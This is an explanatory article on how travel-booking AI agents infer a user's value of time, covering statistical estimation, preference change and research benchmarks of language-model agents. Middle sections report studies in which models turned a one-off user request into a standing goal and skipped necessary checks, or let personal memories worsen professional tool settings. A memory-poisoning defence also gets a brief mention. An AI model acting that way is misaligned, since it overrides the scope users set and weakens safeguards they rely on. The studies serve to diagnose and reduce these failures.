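For flights, the agent can use parts of all three approaches. It should follow Ana's explicit instructions and use her free, attentive choices to estimate what an hour is worth to her. It should correct her choices only for errors of fact, such as misjudging how much time a toll road saves, and it can check a correction by showing her the figures. If she still pays $3 once she knows the toll road saves three minutes, the agent should stop treating the payment as a mistake. She may value her time more than the agent estimated, or she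 may just like the road.

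## Letting the estimate change with the occasion and over time

A separate estimate for each kind of trip would let the agent value Ana's hour at $60 before a client meeting, $30 on an ordinary trip and $15 on holiday. But these estimates would take years to learn, since someone who takes two holidays a year gives the agent few chances to find out what a holiday hour is worth. It is better to start each estimate at Ana's overall average and adjust it as evidence about that kind of trip builds up.

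### Borrowing from her other trips

Statisticians call this partial pooling. An occasion is the circumstances of one choice, such as its purpose, deadline and who pays. The estimate for one kind of occasion is:

estimate = w × occasion average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = n / (n + noise variance / variance between occasions)

Here n is the number of past trips of that kind. The noise variance measures how far off the value suggested by a single trip tends to be, and the variance between occasions measures how much the true values differ between kinds of trip. This is the same calculation that pulled a new user's estimate towards the population average, with Ana's other trips taking the place of other people.

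Suppose the ratio of the two variances is 2, Ana's holiday choices suggest $15 an hour on average, and her overall average is $35.

| Past holidays | w | Estimate for a holiday | Flight the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $35 | B |
| 1 | 0.33 | $28 | B |
| 2 | 0.5 | $25 | A |
| 8 | 0.8 | $19 | A |

After two holidays, the agent buys the right flight for the third. After one client meeting that suggested $60, the estimate for meetings would be $43, and the agent would also buy the right flight for the next meeting. For a kind of trip she has never taken, such as her sister's wedding, the agent starts at $35 and buys B.

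The variance of Ana's three true values is about 350, so a ratio of 2 means a single trip gives a value with a typical error of about $26, twice that of a perfectly priced choice. If all her choices were perfectly priced, the ratio would be about one half, and two holidays would lower the estimate to $19.

*Multilevel Models* (Rocke, 2017) applies partial pooling to measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in Minnesota houses. One county had only two measurements, which averaged 2.599 on a logarithmic scale, while the average across all counties was 1.225. The partially pooled estimate for that county was 1.610, so its own data got a weight of only 28%.

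The overall average should count each kind of trip once, however many trips of that kind the user takes. In a year with one client meeting, one ordinary trip and eight holidays, averaging over individual trips gives only $21, and an agent that started from that figure would buy the slow flight to the wedding.

The agent can't learn from a few trips how much Ana's tastes vary between occasions, so it has to estimate that variance from other users' data. *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) cites evidence that tastes vary mostly between people, but that choice models fit better when they also let each person's tastes vary from one choice to the next. Some of these models treat the variation within a person as random. That may be enough for a planner, but an agent can't use it to identify which of Ana's trips are urgent. For that, the agent needs signals it can observe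 before it books.

### Recognising the occasion

Five signals are especially useful, and the agent can misread all of them:

| Signal | Why it matters | How the agent can misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ana needs time to prepare for a client, but not for a holiday | "Chicago, Sam" in her calendar could be a client or a friend |
| Payer | It determines whose money the agent is spending | She may pay with her own card and claim the fare back |
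| Deadline | Arriving late may cost far more than the hours lost | The meeting is at 9 a.m., but she plans to arrive the night before |
| Companions | A small child may make a long journey much harder | The second passenger may be a friend she would enjoy six hours with |
| Time of day | Early trips are more often for work | She may have picked a 7 a.m. flight because it was cheap |

Even an agent that reads the situation correctly may not know what the person wants. Two of the travellers Sun and colleagues interviewed were each planning to return to a city. One wanted to see familiar places again for the memories, while the other wanted to avoid areas they had already explored. An agent that knew only that both had visited before would have no reason to treat them differently.

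When the agent is unsure what the occasion is, it should weight each possibility by its probability rather than assume the most likely one. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that Ana's trip is a holiday and a 30% chance that it is a client meeting. B is worth $35 less to her than A on a holiday and $100 more before a meeting, so on average B is worth $5.50 more. The agent should buy A only if it is more than 74% sure that the trip is a holiday.

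Misreading an occasion also affects later trips. If the agent records a client meeting as a holiday, alongside two real holidays that suggested $15, the holiday average rises to $30 and the pooled estimate to $32. It then buys B for her next holiday, although it would have bought A if it had never seen the meeting. An agent that is only 70% sure a trip is a holiday can reduce this error by counting it as 0.7 of a holiday and 0.3 of a meeting.

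The agent also has to decide how finely to divide trips. It can't learn a separate value for every combination of facts, because Ana will never take most of those trips. Instead, it can learn one adjustment for each fact, such as adding $25 for a client meeting or subtracting $20 for a holiday, and shrink each adjustment towards zero until there is enough evidence for it. This assumes that each fact has the same effect regardless of the others, but a tight connection may matter much more when Ana is travelling with a child.

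### When preferences change

Ana's values may also change over the years. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe how an assistant's beliefs should respond:

new belief ∝ probability of the latest choice × Σ (chance of moving from the old value to the new one × old belief)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Σ sums over all the old values. The agent first becomes less certain of its beliefs, to allow for a change in preferences since the last choice, then applies Bayes' rule as before. Lu and colleagues use the formula to guide their design but don't compute it. To compute it, an agent would need an assumption about how preferences change.

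If a user's preferences drift gradually, it makes sense to give old choices less weight. With a half-life of six months, a choice counts half as much after six months, a quarter as much after a year and an eighth as much after 18 months. This method is simple, and the agent doesn't need to know why the preferences changed.

However, discounting can undo the benefits of partial pooling for rare occasions, which need a longer half-life than common ones. Suppose Ana takes a holiday every six months. With a six-month half-life, her past holidays count as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on when the agent books the next one, which never adds up to more than one trip. The estimate therefore stays at $28 or more, and the agent buys the wrong flight for every holiday, however many she has taken. With a half-life of two years, a long history would count as about five holidays and the estimate would settle near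 $20.

Discounting is also slow to respond to a new job or a baby, which can suddenly change what an hour is worth to the user. An agent can instead assume that a preference stays the same until it jumps, and look for evidence of a jump. Suppose the agent is sure that an hour on an ordinary trip has been worth $30 to Ana. She now pays $150 extra to save three hours. The logit model gives this choice a 5% chance if her value is still $30, but 82% if it has jumped to $60. If the agent assumed a 2% chance of such a jump before each trip, it should now put the chance that her value has jumped at 26%. A second purchase like this would raise that to 87%. The agent can then give little weight to her choices from before the jump.

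With both methods, the agent can mistake one unusual trip for a lasting change in preference. Suppose Ana's last four ordinary trips were six months apart and each suggested $30. Six months later she flies to her sister's wedding, which the agent records as an ordinary trip, and her choice suggests $60. When she books again after another six months, a half-life of six months gives the wedding trip more weight than the four earlier trips combined, and the estimate is about $45. Equal weights would have given $36.

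Change detection works better if the agent also considers that a trip may be a one-off. Suppose it assumes a 10% chance, on each trip, that Ana values an hour at $60 for that trip only. After she pays the $150, the probability of a lasting change is only 12%. It rises to 50% after a second such purchase and 87% after a third. The agent is less likely to mistake a one-off for a lasting change, but it needs three purchases instead of two to reach the same confidence in a real change.

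The agent could also set an unusual trip aside until it knows more. *CAPTURE* (2026) describes a system that tries to separate real changes in preference from contaminated evidence, such as text that an attacker has planted in the agent's memory. The system quarantines doubtful evidence or asks the user about it before updating the profile. Its advantage was largest on histories the researchers had generated themselves, and smaller but still present with simulated users built by others and with 40 real participants.

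News about Ana's life can help the agent distinguish these cases sooner. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again at the next survey. For 17.5% of the 470 experiences that had happened or were under way, two to five of the six ratings shifted by at least three points.

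So even events that people expect to matter usually leave most of their preferences about the same. Some of the shifts may be noise, since people don't always give the same rating twice. When Ana mentions a new job, the agent should keep her history but give more weight to one surprising purchase. If it first raised the chance of a jump from 2% to 17.5%, it would put the chance of a lasting change at 55% after the same $150 purchase, instead of 12%.

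Language models often fail to make this connection, and forgetting older conversations doesn't help. When Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 only the ten most recent turns of a long history, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8%, partly because the clue to a change was often an event the user had mentioned much earlier. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the accuracy of two newer models by 11 and 22 percentage points. If Ana says she now wants to get home faster, her statement will probably help the agent more than any choice of half-life.

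An agent that stores its conclusions as text also has to remove outdated ones. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user who stops eating pork. A memory system that searched past records for relevant passages still returned her old pork orders and missed the update, while one that kept rewriting a single summary crossed out the old preference.

### When a preference turns up in the wrong place

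An agent can also apply an up-to-date preference to the wrong occasion. The mistake may start when the agent records the preference. Suppose Ana is running late for the wedding and tells her agent to get her there fast, whatever it costs. The agent should remember this as a fact about one trip, but a language model is likely to turn it into a general rule.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models small coding chores with the instruction "you should prioritize speed here". The models then wrote notes for future sessions. Depending on the model, a judge classed 77% to 99% of the notes as recording speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task. When the user instead told the models to stop asking for confirmation, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the instruction.

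Keeping the user's original words helps only partly. In simulated high-stakes tasks that involved a single decision, two of the models skipped a necessary check 4 to 20 times as often with their own notes as with a transcript of the same conversation. But the models still applied the user's request too broadly when they could read what it had been about. Across all the tasks, they skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases with transcripts alone, compared with almost never when they had no memory.

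Lu and colleagues' system records where each preference applies. Each record contains a claim, the evidence for it, its scope, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. For example, a record might state that Ana wants the fastest flight for her sister's wedding only, and cite one message as evidence. These fields raised two agents' accuracy on personalised questions by 1.3 and 1.9 points compared with plain text. However, they don't guarantee that an agent will act on them. On tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, the fields slightly raised the average score, but agents with plain-text memories more often succeeded in all four attempts at a task.

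In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) investigated why a model that can tell a preference is out of place will still apply it. They used 690 requests with 3,557 stored preferences, of which 2,569 did not belong in the answer. They asked four open-weight models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, either to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress" or to answer the request. GPT-5.4 then scored from 1 to 10 how much the answers reflected the preferences that didn't belong.

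On one of the datasets, Google's Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the out-of-place preferences, but its leakage score was 9.44 out of 10 when it answered the same requests. Simple classifiers could still read the right label from the models' internal activations while the models were preparing an answer, which shows that the information was still present.

Asking for labels and an answer together made the labels worse. The share of out-of-place preferences that Ministral-3-8B, the smallest model, correctly rejected fell from 84% to 19%. To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured each model's leaning as the log-probability of "Apply" minus that of "Suppress". Merely telling a model that it would write a personalised answer afterwards raised this score, while telling it to write a fixed phrase had little or no effect. The models still ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones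 about as well as before, so the instruction to write a personalised answer had mainly lowered their threshold for applying a preference.

Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from low to high left leakage at about 8 on the same dataset. Subtracting the measured shift from the score worked better. On the requests kept for testing, it raised the share of out-of-place preferences that Ministral-3-8B rejected from 15% to 71%, although the model also rejected more of the suitable ones. This correction requires access to the model's probabilities. A simpler remedy was to have the model label the preferences in a separate call, then give it those labels when it wrote the answer. Gemma's leakage fell from 9.44 to 1.06, and its answers reflected the suitable preferences as well as before. On another dataset, leakage fell only from 8.30 to 5.23.

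*PairPref* (2026) found a similar gap using 1,227 pairs of situations that test whether models apply a stored preference only when it should guide the answer. Models often chose the appropriate reply from a list, but when they wrote their own, they applied the preference in both situations.

These studies scored written text, which a user can read and reject. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied actions instead in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent must choose settings for a professional tool, in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The agent's memory held five or six episodes from the user's private life that reflected a trait, such as hating to wait or always picking the cheapest option. In one scenario, the memory shows that the user skims novels, and the agent chooses a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before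 merging a large product catalogue.

Dabas and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the trait memories, 38% to 83% of critical settings were worse than with no memory, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. The problem persisted with three popular memory systems, which often removed the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction.

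These figures come from worst cases, so they don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. A language model rewrote each scenario over several attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and the memories sometimes shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove that overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. Real tools do have vulnerable settings, though. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools, and the researchers induced drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they sampled, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools.

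Two remedies were only partly successful. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A small model that filtered memories beforehand removed every irrelevant one from the 105 scenarios, where private life and work were easy to separate. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. One of these cases required it to infer that a follower of the philosopher Peter Singer probably wants vegetarian meals.

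Dabas and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for using what they know about a user and rarely penalises them for using it in the wrong place. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, similarly criticises preference benchmarks for treating closer adherence to a user's preferences as always better. *PairPref* and the datasets that Jang and colleagues used are exceptions.

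Ana's flights are harder to sort than most of these test cases because her holiday choices are partly relevant to her other trips. A filter has to keep or drop the memory that she took the slow flight in July, while partial pooling can give it a little weight. If the agent stores her choices as numbers for each kind of occasion, a language model only has to classify the trip, rather than work out which trips "Ana likes cheap flights" applies to. Jang and colleagues' results suggest doing this in a separate call, before asking the model to book. The formula can then choose the flight, using the model's probabilities for each kind of trip if the kind of trip is unclear.

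## How well language-model agents infer preferences from histories

Many language-model agents infer a user's preferences without a choice formula, by reading some version of her history while they fill in a booking. Developers can put the whole history in the prompt, retrieve only the parts that look relevant, or have the model keep a written summary of her preferences. They can also train the model on many histories to improve how it uses them.

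### Reading, retrieving and summarising

A language model given the whole record of a user's choices in its prompt has all the evidence but must work out which choices are informative. A logit model does this automatically, and it produces an estimate and a measure of uncertainty that a developer can check. A language model that goes straight from history to booking produces neither. In the flight task that Tsvilodub and colleagues used, the choices of Gemma-2 9B, a small model from 2024, matched those of the ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as random guesses would.

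Retrieval shortens the record by searching for passages that resemble the request, which can leave out important evidence. Suppose Ana's record shows that, on ordinary trips, she paid $80 extra to save three hours and later refused to pay $120. The choice model estimates that she values an hour at about $29 if it has both choices, $46 if the search returns only the purchase, and $23 if it returns only the refusal. The $23 estimate would lead the agent to buy her the wrong flight on her next ordinary trip. Both passages mention flights and fares, but searching by similarity to the request does little to ensure that they are returned together.

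A written summary can cover all of a user's choices, but it leaves out the prices. "Ana likes faster flights if they aren't too expensive" fits both of Ana's choices, but an agent can't determine from it whether $100 is too expensive. The summary also leaves out how many choices it is based on, so the agent can't determine how much one new choice should change it.

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares these approaches on 4,695 requests, each paired with one of 459 histories. A history contains about 15 past conversations and the calls the agent made to tools such as a restaurant search. Each request leaves out a setting that depends on taste, and the agent has to fill it in. In "recall" requests, the right value appears in the history several times. In "induction" requests, it appears once, and other choices support it.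 In "transfer" requests, it never appears. For example, if a user who has booked cheap restaurants, visited free attractions and rented compact cars asks for a flight, the agent should choose economy class.

The table shows average scores for five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on requests that came with no other context. Scores run from 0 to 100, and both wrong and missing settings lower them.

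| What the model receives | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Retrieved passages | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| Linked notes (A-MEM) | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| Revised hypothesis (PREFINE) | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

Retrieval did worse than using the whole history on all three kinds of request. It did slightly better overall when the request included the opening turns of the current conversation, which gave the search more to match.

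In PREFINE, Yoon and colleagues' own method, a language model writes a hypothesis about the user after each conversation, using the previous hypothesis, the new conversation and the tool calls in it. A verifier, also a language model, then checks against the whole record whether the hypothesis is supported by the evidence, general enough to reuse, possible for an agent to act on, and consistent over time. If the hypothesis fails, the verifier explains why and the first model tries again, up to five times. The resulting hypothesis adds about 26 tokens (pieces of words) to the prompt, compared with 97 to 1,083 for the retrieval and memory systems.

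The verifier accounts for most of the gain. In a test with three smaller models, an unverified hypothesis scored 21.5 on requests without context. After five rounds of revision, the score fell to 13.4 without a verifier and rose to 57.9 with one. Evidently, a model that rewrites its own summary without returning to the evidence can make the summary less faithful to that evidence.

PREFINE's 32.3 on transfer is still low, and the transfer task relies on a questionable assumption. Yoon and colleagues grouped cheap restaurants, compact cars, one-star hotels and economy flights under a single preference for low cost, but Ana might eat at cheap restaurants so that she can afford faster flights. The researchers asked 19 people whether such settings express the same preference, and the answers mostly agreed with their grouping. This shows that people see economy class as the cheap option, but not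 that people who eat cheaply also fly cheaply. The histories can't show that either, because many of the users were composites of separate conversations.

### Training an agent on histories

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by scoring its attempts at many tasks and making the better attempts more likely. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used it to train an agent to plan trips from what a user had clicked, saved and booked.

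One travel-planning benchmark has 11,400 tasks, 2,400 of them for testing. Each task includes a history of about 40 past actions on average. The hotels, restaurants and attractions come from a large Chinese travel platform. The user makes a request, such as a three-day trip to Beijing, without stating any preferences, and the agent has to infer them from the history. In one example, the agent found Hunan restaurants and luxury hotels in the history, saved "spicy" and "5-star" to its memory, and used them in its search.

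The agent, called B2T-Agent, learned from this reward:

reward = penalty + format × (common-sense score + preference score)

The penalty is −1 if a tool or memory call returns an error, and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the plan has the right structure, and 0 otherwise. The model generates several plans for each request, and training favours those with higher rewards.

On the hardest tasks, which average 67 past actions and cover every category of preference, the results were:

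| Agent | Preference rules met | Plans that met all preference rules | Plans that met every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 31.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on worked examples | 33.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| B2T-Agent, built on Qwen3-14B | 41.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The last column understates how well the models read histories, because 22 of the 32 rules have nothing to do with the user's tastes. For example, hotel check-in must be after 6 p.m., and the plan can't leave more than two hours idle between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Only 3.1% of GPT-4.1's plans for the hardest tasks met all 22. The share of preference rules met is more informative, and the trained agent clearly beats GPT-4.1 on it, though GPT-4.1 is now well out of date.

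Small differences in the other columns deserve little weight because some of the reported results are inconsistent. On the medium tasks, Cheng and colleagues report that 7.0% of GPT-4.1's plans met every rule but only 3.0% met the common-sense rules, which is impossible. The 7.0% is also higher than the 6.2% for their own B2T-Agent, which they say did best at every level.

The histories helped. Without them, a smaller version of B2T-Agent had to ask a simulated user for about two rounds of clarification to do as well on easy tasks, three on medium ones and five on hard ones.

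But these histories are much cleaner than Ana's. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them while playing users with assigned profiles. Some clicks were random browsing, but every saved or booked item fitted the profile, so an agent trained on this data would probably treat a flight that Ana's employer made her take as her own preference.

Agents also learn only what the training reward measures. Behavior2Trip's preference rules cover attributes such as hotel stars, cuisine, seat class and means of transport. Price appears as a budget and as bands, such as 80 to 150 yuan a person for a "moderate" meal. No rule rewards the agent for paying the right amount to save an hour.

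A choice model can supply a better training signal than users' true choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B from an earlier study of the flight task, one trained on the flights users wanted and the other on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations. The first later agreed with the assistant 69% of the time and the second 84%. This measure favours the second version because it was trained to copy the assistant, but its mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the flight the assistant ranked last an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the first version. A likely reason is that a user's true choice after one round often depends on tastes that can't yet be inferred from the evidence, while the assistant's recommendation is based on the evidence so far.

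### How much weight a cue deserves

People also reveal preferences in ordinary conversation, where some remarks are much stronger evidence than others. In *From Profiling to Synthesis*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called IBA-Bench. GPT-5.1 wrote long histories for 400 invented people, in which only about one turn in 100 is relevant to a task. The 6,962 tasks range from writing a report to booking tickets, and some require the agent to notice that the user's circumstances have changed. For example, a user who likes spicy food may ask the agent to order dinner just after having a wisdom tooth out.

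IBA-Agent begins by searching the user's history with several queries. One looks for decisions in which the user weighed cost against quality, time against thoroughness, or convenience against another preference. This partly solves the problem with ordinary retrieval, because a search for trade-offs could find that Ana paid for a faster train even though her request mentions only a flight.

A language model then scores each passage it finds, and the agent keeps those with at least 5 points out of 10:

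| Evidence in the passage | Points |
|---|---|
| The user corrects the assistant's work | 3–4 |
| The user complains or reacts strongly | 3–4 |
| The user states a preference | 2 |
| The user's behaviour implies a preference | 1 |

These weights stop the agent from reading too much into a single ambiguous act. The agent can keep a passage that records both a correction and a stated preference. But a passage that records only purchases gets one point, even if Ana bought the faster flight five times, and an agent that followed the scale strictly would discard it. Those purchases might be most of the evidence for a choice model. The scale also ignores price, which affects how much a purchase reveals.

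IBA-Agent outperformed ordinary retrieval. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the underlying model, ordinary retrieval averaged 66.9 out of 100 and IBA-Agent averaged 78.8, or 81.9 when the model could decide which of the agent's modules to call. On transport tasks, the corresponding scores were 70.7, 78.0 and 80.2. Claude Code and Hermes Agent, two general-purpose agents running on the same model, scored about 63 overall. Removing the search module lowered IBA-Agent's score by 8.3 points on a sample of 1,000 tasks, and by 12.9 points on transport.

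The ranking is more reliable than the scores. Song and colleagues used three language models as judges, and the score for DeepSeek-V3.2 with ordinary retrieval ranged from 58.0 to 73.7 depending on the judge. That range is wider than IBA-Agent's improvement, but IBA-Agent scored higher with all three judges. The tested models were also better at answering questions about a user's preferences than at acting on them, as the studies of misapplied memories also found.

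### When the user changes her mind mid-conversation

Suppose Ana asks for a fast flight and a hotel near her client's office, then writes that the meeting is cancelled but she will still go, to see a friend who lives nearby. The agent should now value her time less but keep the hotel. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on this kind of revision, using 153 conversations with 570 user turns. Each model received a traveller's profile, so the benchmark measures how well agents use and update known preferences rather than how well they infer them.

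For each turn, the benchmark keeps a hidden list of what the plan must satisfy:

current requirements = (earlier requirements + new ones) − withdrawn ones

Chen and colleagues keep similar lists for softer preferences and for conditions such as the weather. Whatever the user hasn't withdrawn still applies.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best plans overall, scoring 0.74 out of 1 for carrying out new requests and 0.77 for preserving earlier ones. Its plans scored 0.90 on explicit requirements but only 0.64 on preferences derived from the profile. When bad weather or a closure disrupted a trip, the model chose the right kind of response 90% of the time but scored only 0.60 for carrying out the change. In the longest conversations, an ambiguous request at the third turn lowered that score to 0.41.

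It also scored 0.39 on comfort and pace, and 99% of its plans had problems such as overfull days or tight connections. Evidently, the models could produce itineraries that were feasible in theory, but they gave too little weight to the traveller's time and energy, even when given a profile.

### What the benchmarks count as right

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, July 2025), an earlier benchmark, illustrates how much the scoring matters. It had models plan trips for a simulated user who revealed preferences gradually, through hints. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of those preferences by asking. On average, the models' answers satisfied every preference only 20% of the time.

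The best Trip+ scores suggest that agents have improved since then, at least at carrying out explicit requirements. Researchers now also study long histories and preferences that change. But the tests differ too much to calculate the size of the improvement from their scores.

UserBench gives full marks for the most cost-effective option that satisfies every preference, 0.8 for any other option that satisfies them all, and zero for the rest. Price therefore affects the score only among options that meet every preference. If "short flights" is one of Ana's preferences, flight A gets zero however cheap it is.

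The newer benchmarks don't make agents trade price against other things either:

| Benchmark | What counts as right | How price enters |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior2Trip | The plan fits the user's assigned profile and the common-sense rules | As bands and a total budget |
| Yoon and colleagues' tool-calling benchmark | The missing setting fits the preference that most of the evidence supports | As cheap or expensive options |
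| IBA-Bench | Each scored detail fits the user's tastes and current situation | As a range, such as 20 to 30 yuan for a meal |
| Trip+ | The plan satisfies the requirements and preferences still in force | As a budget, hotel prices compared with others in the city, and a count of expensive meals |

In Trip+, a traveller who cares about hotel value gives full marks to an average nightly price at or below the city's median, half marks up to the 75th percentile, and none above that. A traveller who dislikes changing trains or planes gives full marks for no changes, half for one and none for two or more. Under that rule, avoiding a change earns the same score whether it costs 50 yuan or 5,000. Chen and colleagues call these scores coarse design choices, and recommend calibrating them with surveys and people's real choices.

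### From matching attributes to dollars an hour

A high score on such a benchmark would show that an agent can discover that Ana likes fast, direct flights, but not how much the agent would pay for one. At the original prices, an agent would buy flight B whether it valued her hour at $30 or $300. If B's fare rose to $460, the agent using $300 would still buy it, while the agent using $30 would sensibly switch to A. A test that checked only for a fast, direct flight would pass the $300 agent and fail the $30 one.

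Low scores are somewhat more informative. An agent that can't identify a user's preference for direct flights is unlikely to estimate correctly what that user would pay for one. But an agent can also score low for unrelated reasons, such as booking a hotel check-in before 6 p.m.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring directly, in money, how well models infer a user's preferences. The researchers gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms, on behalf of a user who relied on them for every decision. The rooms cost HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night and differed in view, floor, cancellation terms and other features. The researchers fitted a logit model to the answers and converted its coefficients into willingness to pay, much as Kireyev did. In some versions, the prompt included one or three of the user's past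 choices.

Only the larger models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) gave usable estimates of willingness to pay for a room's features. Without a user history, these estimates were generally higher than those for guests in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. They rose further when the history showed the user choosing the more expensive room, and fell when it showed the user choosing the cheaper one.

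The experiment can't show whether the models changed their figures by the right amount, because Reusens and colleagues made up the histories with rules such as "always chose the cheaper room", so there was no true willingness to pay to compare with those figures. Some examples were random pairs, in which the cheaper room could also be the better one, and choosing it would reveal very little. If Ana's agent starts at $35 an hour and her choices justify $29, lowering the figure to $20 moves it in the right direction but too far, and the agent buys the wrong flight.

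No study yet seems to have given a language model one traveller's choices, asked what an hour is worth to that person, and compared the answer with a known value. Yan and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's value of time in dollars, but without giving it any user history. Arcanjo and colleagues asked a model directly how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, but judged the method by how well it predicted choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues simulated users with known weights on price and duration, but mainly tested whether the model recommended the right flight.

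A developer can at least make the agent state its estimate. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to copy a Bayesian agent that recommends films. The model writes down its estimates of eight preference weights, uses them to score every candidate, and recommends the film with the highest score. A travel agent built this way might write that an hour is worth $29 to Ana, which makes the total cost $354 for flight A and $347 for flight B. The $29 could still be wrong, but Ana could correct it before the agent bought a ticket.

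## Asking the user, and deciding when to ask

Ana's agent can also ask her what an hour is worth on a particular trip. But each question takes her time, and people can't always put what they want into words. So the agent has to work out which questions she can answer, and when an answer would improve its choice enough to justify interrupting her.

### Written instructions compared with past choices

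*Should I State or Should I Show?* gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have liked to avoid but never ruled out. The researchers compared past choices with written instructions in early 2026.

Each of the 267 participants made 13 choices between two lotteries, such as a certain sum and a chance of a larger one. They could look back at these choices while they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. Then they made 13 new, similar choices. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each person's earlier choices and another copy that person's instructions, and counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted. Bonus payments could depend on the agents' choices as well as the participants' own, so people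 had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

The model was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, 71% with instructions and 74% with past choices. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they weren't easy ones, but two easy choices raised accuracy only to 68%. Similarly, buying a flight that nearly everyone would buy reveals little about Ana's value of time.

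The main problem with the instructions was that people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a description of each person from the 13 choices, another copy of Claude given only that description was right 73% of the time. These descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own instructions. An agent could therefore draft a description of how Ana trades money for time and let her correct it. How useful the draft is would depend on the model, though, since descriptions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own instructions.

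Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants were poor judges of which worked better for them. When one of the two agents was more accurate, only 56% picked that agent to act for them, which is not significantly better than chance. Asking Ana which source to trust may therefore not help much. Models also differ in which source they follow. When a person's instructions and choices pointed to different lotteries, agents given both sources followed the instructions 67% of the time if they ran on Claude and 49% if they ran on GPT-5.4.

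The experiment favored past choices over written instructions, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones and the participants' circumstances stayed the same. An instruction such as "pay for speed before client meetings" is most useful when the next trip differs from earlier ones. Also, no one asked the participants what their instructions had left out.

Some people are much better at instructing agents than others. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) had participants write instructions for agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them in simulations, and earned more if their agents got better deals. They all had the same goal, so differences in taste should not have affected the results.

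The outcomes still varied at least as much as in negotiations between people. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no access to them, and a numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63%. Better models made little difference. Negotiating well and describing what one's time is worth are different skills, so these percentages may not apply to travel. But they are a good reason not to make the quality of Ana's bookings depend on how well she writes prompts.

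An interview can do some of that work. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Anthropic turned their answers into instructions for agents that traded real goods for them.

### Preferences that need examples or explanations

An interview works only if people already have preferences to report. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that they often don't. Someone buying their first hiking boots can state a size and a budget. But they can't say how deep the tread should be if they have never heard that tread depth affects which terrain is safe. Their model of users, CoPref, sorts features by what a person needs before forming a preference:

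| Kind of feature | What the person needs | How it might apply to Ana's flights |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | The latest time she can arrive |
| Experience | Examples to react to | How much she would pay for a roomier seat |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether to book two separate tickets, which could leave her stranded if the first flight is late |

Saracay and colleagues tested this idea on 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both kinds. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. The study was small, and it didn't check whether people would stick to those preferences when they paid for a sweater. It did show that an agent may need to explain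 a feature to one person when it could simply ask another about it.

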